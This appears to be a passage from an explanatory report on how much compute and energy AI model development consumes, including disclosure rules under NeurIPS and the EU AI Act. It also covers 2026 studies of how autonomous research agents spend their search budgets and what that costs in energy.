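| OLMo models, 2025 study | 0.50 | energy | tuning, data tests, failed runs |
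| BLOOM | 1.7 | emissions | intermediate runs and model evaluation |
| MiniMax | 3.4 | dollars | all other research compute |
| Olmo 3 | 4.3 | energy | tuning, data tests, failed runs |
| Z.ai | 7.1 | dollars | all other research compute |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.4 | dollars | all other research compute |

Publishing the multiplier would be much better than publishing nothing, but the range from 0.26 to 9.4 does not rank projects by waste. A project's multiplier depends on the unit, on what the team counts as development and on how many final models share the experiments, so a developer would need to publish those three things as well. One project's multiplier is also not a sound basis for estimating another's emissions. For example, Olmo 3's ratio of about five does not justify multiplying the published emissions of any new model by five.

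### What researchers and companies have to disclose

Most developers that publish energy or carbon figures still report only final runs. Meta gave electricity and carbon figures for the final runs of its Llama models, assuming that the GPUs drew maximum power throughout, and Google published a single emissions total for pretraining its Gemma models. Patterson and colleagues defended the focus on final runs in 2021 because outsiders cannot check claims about preliminary work. The Olmo studies weaken that defence. Readers cannot fully check their figures either, but the tables are detailed enough to reveal the mistaken comparison with 2025, and measuring a whole project was evidently feasible for a non-profit laboratory.

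NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, comes closest to asking researchers to report development compute. Its 2025 paper checklist asks for the compute used in each experimental run and an estimate of the total. The accompanying guidelines say a paper should also disclose whether the full project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of preliminary or failed experiments.

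Under the guidelines, authors need only disclose whether a project used more compute than the paper reports, not how much more. If the grammar project's team had submitted its paper under this rule and reported the 24 tuning jobs and their 2,880 GPU-hours, a sentence saying that the team had also run preliminary experiments would have been enough. Readers would not have learned that the whole project took 240,000 GPU-hours. Authors can also answer "no" to a checklist question if they explain why. Some "yes" answers may be unreliable too, since Magnusson and colleagues, who studied an earlier checklist in natural language processing, suspected that some authors ticked every box without checking. The rule also applies only to papers submitted to the conference, so it does not cover the technical reports in which companies announce their largest models.

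Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to keep technical documentation. An annex lists what this must contain, including the computing used to train the model, the training time and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing used.

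The annex does not mention hyperparameter searches, failed runs or abandoned models. A company can reasonably read "of the model" as the energy for training the version it releases, and the documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers has an entry for the energy used for training. So the Act does not clearly require anyone to document development runs. A company with OpenAI's 2024 spending pattern could comply by reporting the energy for about a tenth of its research compute.

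The Commission, the EU's executive, could close the gap, because the Act lets it set detailed methods for measuring the computing and energy in this documentation. It would have to decide what counts as training. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, already includes synthetic data generation in the computing used for training when regulators judge whether a model is large enough to pose a "systemic risk". If the Commission took the same approach here, Olmo 3's 675 tonnes for synthetic data would be counted with the final runs, but the 2,757 tonnes for development would still be left out.

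Providers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities when asked, but they do not have to publish it. The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence unless they pose a systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about a ninth of that, so the Act would probably not have required its developers to document any energy use.

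Morrison, Na and colleagues point to a separate article of the AI Act and a bill proposed in the United States in 2024 as first steps towards voluntary standards for reporting environmental impact. They argue that policy action is needed to make this impact public, from hardware manufacturing to the use of finished models.

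## 2026: AI agents choose and run the trials

In most of the searches described so far, a person or a fixed algorithm such as random search chose the trials. In 2026, researchers increasingly used AI agents to choose them. These agents are language models that write code, run it, read the results and decide what to run next.

### How the loop works

The best-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. The agent starts with a short program that trains a small language model on one GPU, and its goal is to lower the model's validation loss. It repeats four steps:

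1. Edit the training program, for example by changing the learning rate or the network's design.
2. Train the model for about five minutes.
3. Compare the validation loss with the best so far.
4. Keep the edit if the loss fell, and otherwise go back to the previous version.

Each trial trains for five minutes, which gives about 12 trials an hour, or about 100 overnight. The fixed training time makes trials on the same machine comparable whatever the agent changed, but not trials on different machines, since a faster GPU processes more text in five minutes.

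AIDE, an agent from 2025, keeps a tree of programs instead of a single current version. Each node is a complete program with its validation score, and each edge is an edit. At every step, AIDE drafts a new program, repairs one that crashed, or makes one change to a program that works. ML-Master, a similar agent, chooses which program to edit next with a formula that favors both branches with good results so far and branches the search has rarely visited.

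These loops are harder to compare fairly than ordinary hyperparameter searches. The agent can change anything in the program, so there is no search space to publish. Each trial also depends on earlier results, so one run is not enough to estimate a tuning curve with Dodge and colleagues' formula, which assumes independent trials. Measuring how much an agent's result varies requires repeating the whole search.

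### How agents spend their budgets

Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, studied the agents AIDE and ML-Master on nine prediction tasks with tabular data. Both agents used the language model GPT-5-mini, and each run had two hours on 22 CPU cores, with ten runs per task. These trials are far smaller than training a large network, but the study shows in detail how the agents used their time.

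In AIDE's runs, 46% of the programs hit a bug that had already occurred in the same run. When a program crashes, AIDE uses the error message only to repair that program, so it repeats the mistake in other branches. Au and colleagues added a shared list of known bugs and fixes, which cut this share to 7.8%. The number of runs that scored in the top 10% of the human leaderboard rose from 22 to 38 out of 90.

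The agents also tended to stop after a few working programs, with much of the budget left, and skipped hyperparameter tuning. When they continued, they often wrote nearly the same program again.

Agents can waste GPU time even when the GPUs are busy. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) gave eight models research questions to answer with simulated GPUs, which replay the timing and results of real training runs. The agents used 52% of their GPU time for work needed to answer the questions and 22% for unnecessary work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%.

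In one task, the agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had to decide which of nine optimizers to adopt. A candidate had to reach a lower loss than the baseline without training more than 25% longer. The first half hour of training was enough to rule out eight of the nine, but Claude ran all 50 available training runs to the end. Its answer was right, but it took 19 hours on four GPUs, which were busy 93% of the time, compared with 4 hours for a schedule that stopped those eight early.

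Telling agents to keep every GPU busy raised the share of unneeded work from 21% to 26%. It worked better to have the agent first write a plan listing which early results would make other runs unnecessary, then have ordinary code carry out the plan. This removed over 80% of the extra time across five models. Pakhomov and colleagues chose their nine tasks from 28 designs partly because agents wasted time on them, so these percentages do not estimate waste in everyday research.

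### Two ways to make an agent tune

Au and colleagues tried to make the agents use their leftover budget for tuning. The first method adds instructions to the prompt to get a working baseline, run trials that use little compute to find which hyperparameters matter most, and tune those once other improvements stall.

The second method changes the search itself. A language model grades the tuning in each program from 0 (none) to 3 (extensive), and the grade alters the score that AIDE uses to decide which program to develop:

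$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} + 0.1\, s\, (r_{\text{tuning}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{reuse}})$$

Here $s$ is normally the size of the score, and the other two rewards depend on how varied the code is and how it reuses parameters. Weak tuning lowers the score throughout the search, but strong tuning raises it only in the later stages, so that the agent explores widely first.

The table gives the change in AIDE's average score. The last column, calculated from the same paper's baseline results, gives what the change would be if failed baseline runs counted as zero and the only improvement was that those runs now succeeded with a typical score.

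| Task | Failed baseline runs (of 10) | Prompt | Reward | Both | Expected from fewer failures alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E8 | 4 | +0.384 | +0.387 | +0.388 | +0.388 |
| Playground S5E12 | 3 | +0.218 | +0.218 | +0.218 | +0.218 |
| Playground S5E7 | 1 | +0.097 | +0.097 | +0.097 | +0.097 |
| Playground S5E6 | 2 | +0.067 | +0.063 | +0.064 | +0.067 |
| Spaceship Titanic | 1 | +0.110 | +0.105 | +0.098 | +0.079 |
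| Wine Quality | 2 | +0.100 | +0.047 | +0.081 | +0.075 |
| Playground S5E3 | 1 | +0.014 | +0.004 | +0.011 | +0.089 |
| GNSS | 2 | −0.036 | −0.032 | −0.030 | +0.193 |
| Cirrhosis (lower is better) | 1 | +0.035 | +0.028 | +0.024 | +0.039 |

Au and colleagues conclude that AIDE tunes too little and that guidance improved it on seven of the nine tasks. But the last column suggests that fewer failures would account for almost exactly the reported change on the first four tasks, which include the two largest gains. On Spaceship Titanic and Wine Quality, the gains exceed what fewer failures would explain by about 0.03, which is less than the spread between baseline runs. On S5E3 and GNSS, the guided agent seems to have done worse than the baseline runs that succeeded.

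This reading is uncertain because the standard errors Au and colleagues report are too small for averages that include zeros. If it is right, the guidance mainly made AIDE more reliable, perhaps because the instructions begin with getting a working baseline. Greater reliability is useful but is not evidence that the agent found better hyperparameters.

The plain instructions did about as well as the reward, and combining the two added little. The reward also pushed ML-Master towards a tuning method that crashed. The agent's memory recorded the crash but not its cause, so the agent kept trying variants of the same code.

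### A better design or more search

Papers on research agents usually propose a new design, such as a different tree search or a team of agents, and report that it beats an older one. These comparisons have the same problem as comparisons between models tuned with unequal budgets. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, points out that the same agents with the same tools score higher if the system makes several attempts and keeps the best. Readers may credit the design for a gain that came from the extra attempts.

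Best-of-N at a matched budget tests whether a new agent design does better than repeated runs of the plain agent. If the new design has a budget $B$, the researcher also runs the plain agent $N$ times with a budget of $B/N$ each, and compares the new design with the best of those runs.

Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Fork-and-Flush*. They had noticed that separate runs of one agent on the same task got stuck at very different scores. Eight runs on one programming-contest problem ended with scores from 68.3 to 100, and each run mostly refined the ideas it had started with. Their method starts four agents and keeps the best. After one-third and two-thirds of the budget, it copies the current best agent's files to four new agents with empty chat histories, gives each about 6% of the budget, and continues with the one that scores highest.

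They compared this with one long run and with the best of four short runs on 13 tasks, including packing puzzles, code-breaking and designing a small image classifier. The first row of the table shows the average over all 13 tasks, with each task's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Task | One long run | Best of 4 | Fork-and-flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 13, rescaled | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
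| order-add (finding a good ordering) | 24.6 | 26.2 | 49.5 |
| relay-lay (an algorithm puzzle) | 72.59 | 72.74 | 72.81 |
| LWE-rec (code-breaking) | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |

Fork-and-flush, which combines copying with clearing the chat history, scored 0.31 higher than a single run. Starting again four times would have gained 0.07, so the remaining 0.24 is good evidence for the method itself. Cai and colleagues tested the two steps separately on 11 tasks. A single run scored 0.45, clearing alone 0.55, copying alone 0.57, and both together 0.71.

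Fork-and-flush probably does better partly because it wastes less work. In best-of-4, the winning run gets only 25% of the budget. Under the schedule above, the winning line in fork-and-flush gets about 46%, from three turns of 6% each and another 28% when the leader works alone.

Rescaling makes tiny differences look large, as on relay-lay, where the best and worst averages differ by 0.3%. Cai and colleagues also matched budgets only in language-model tokens, so an agent that ran longer experiments for the same number of tokens would have used more computing without it counting against the budget. The budget also leaves out any search used to choose fork-and-flush's own settings, such as the number of copies and their timing.

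Cai and colleagues gave three smaller models logic problems of increasing size. Results varied little between runs when a problem was very easy or far too hard, and most when the model scored about halfway between random guessing and the reference solver. Best-of-N is therefore strongest as a baseline on tasks at the edge of an agent's ability, which is where researchers usually test new designs.

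When other researchers held the language model and time limit constant, the differences between agents were often small. In *Auto-MD-bench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the same language model and 12 hours for each of 15 medical prediction tasks. They scored how well each prediction model ranked patients or timed its alarms. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, averaged 0.517, and the same agent following Karpathy's protocol averaged 0.518. AIDE averaged 0.474, below the 0.487 averaged by simple models with fixed hyperparameters. The simple models also predicted risks much more accurately than all four agents, which had not been instructed to improve that accuracy.

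### Many short trials or a few long ones

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods for agents on nine goals, such as minimizing the number of weights in a small language model while keeping its validation loss below a limit. Each search had 100 trials of up to 600 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU. The simplest method, which tries one change at a time and keeps improvements, came second with both language models tested, ahead of several much more elaborate methods.

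Methods with the same trial limit used different numbers of trials. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one method used an average of only 15 of its 100 trials and another used 30, while two used all 100. The final score also does not show how quickly a method reached it. Four methods reached the same result on one goal, the first after 12 trials and the last after 99.

An agent with a fixed number of GPU-hours must also choose how long each trial should last. Chen and colleagues ran four searches for the smallest model that met a loose quality limit of 2.0 bits per byte (lower is better). Each search had 20 GPU-hours of training but a different trial length. The starting program had 50 million weights.

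| Time per trial | Trials | Weights in the smallest model | Its loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 s | 60 | 0.12 million | 1.99 |
| 2,400 s | 30 | 3.2 million | 1.20 |
| 4,800 s | 15 | 11.5 million | 1.06 |
| 6,000 s | 12 | 7.9 million | 1.15 |

The search with the shortest trials found by far the smallest model, but that model only just met the limit. The search method tests up to eight changes per round and builds on the best four programs, so 12 trials allow fewer than two full rounds and 60 allow seven. Longer trials produced better models, but improvement beyond the limit did not count toward the goal. Chen and colleagues caution that the searches also differed in which programs they happened to try, so the table does not identify the best trial length. There was only one search at each length, so the reversal between the last two rows may be due to chance.

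Short trials can also favour programs that do well only in short runs. Chen and colleagues took programs that agents had found with 10-minute trials and trained them for an hour. In 30 minutes, one reached a loss that took the starting program about 48 minutes. But its learning rate had fallen almost to zero by then, and after an hour the starting program had the lower loss, 0.930 against 0.948. Any proxy task carries this risk, and an agent that sees only 10-minute results cannot detect it.

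### The energy of an agent-run search

Nobody seems to have published a measured energy total for an agent-run training search that counts both the trials and the agent's own language-model calls. Published budgets cover one or the other. Chen and colleagues report GPU time for the trials, and Cai and colleagues report the agent's token use.

An agent's own energy use is hard to estimate because the agent rereads its whole history at every step. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with a coding agent and found that 95% of the tokens were stored text that the model read again. EcoLogits, a common estimator, leaves out this text and puts a typical call at 0.71 watt-hours, while Vartziotis and colleagues' model includes it and gives 11.5 watt-hours. Neither estimate has been checked against power meters for calls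 with such long histories. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the text an agent reads makes up over 99% of its tokens, so a carbon estimate based only on the text it writes misses most of the load.

A third figure comes from *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), which takes 33.8 watt-hours for a long GPT-5 call, with 10,000 tokens read and 1,500 written.

One search in Chen and colleagues' benchmark can serve as a worked example. It rests on these assumptions:

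- **Trials:** all 100 run for the full 600 seconds, and the A100 draws 0.4 kW, about its maximum.
- **Overheads:** the server factor of 1.74 used for Olmo 3, and a PUE of 1.2.
- **Agent:** 15 calls per trial. Chen and colleagues' simple methods use three agents per round, to propose, carry out and review a change, and the engineer's agent averaged about five calls per request.
- **Electricity:** 0.384 kg of CO2e per kWh, the US average that Vartziotis and colleagues use.

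The trials then take 100 × (600 / 3,600) × 0.4 × 1.74 × 1.2 ≈ 13.9 kWh. The agent makes 1,500 calls.

| Energy assumed per call | Agent's calls | Whole search | Emissions | Agent's share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 Wh | 1.1 kWh | 15 kWh | 5.8 kg | 7% |
| 11.5 Wh | 17 kWh | 31 kWh | 12 kg | 55% |
| 33.8 Wh | 51 kWh | 65 kWh | 25 kg | 78% |

The estimate leaves out compiling, validation and hardware manufacturing. The middle row may be too high for this search, because the 11.5 watt-hour figure is based on a history of about 150,000 tokens, while Chen and colleagues' simple methods start each round with a fresh chat. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting each task with a fresh chat would have cut their engineer's total by about 60%.

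Even so, the agent may use as much energy as the trials when trials are short. Under these assumptions, a 10-minute trial uses about 139 watt-hours, about as much as 12 calls at 11.5 watt-hours each.

With longer trials, GPU time makes up most of the cost. In the optimizer task from ComputeWise, the agent's tokens cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520. On real H100 GPUs drawing 0.6 kW, with the same overheads, the agent's 19 hours on four GPUs would use about 95 kWh. The 4-hour schedule would use about 20 kWh and give the same answer.
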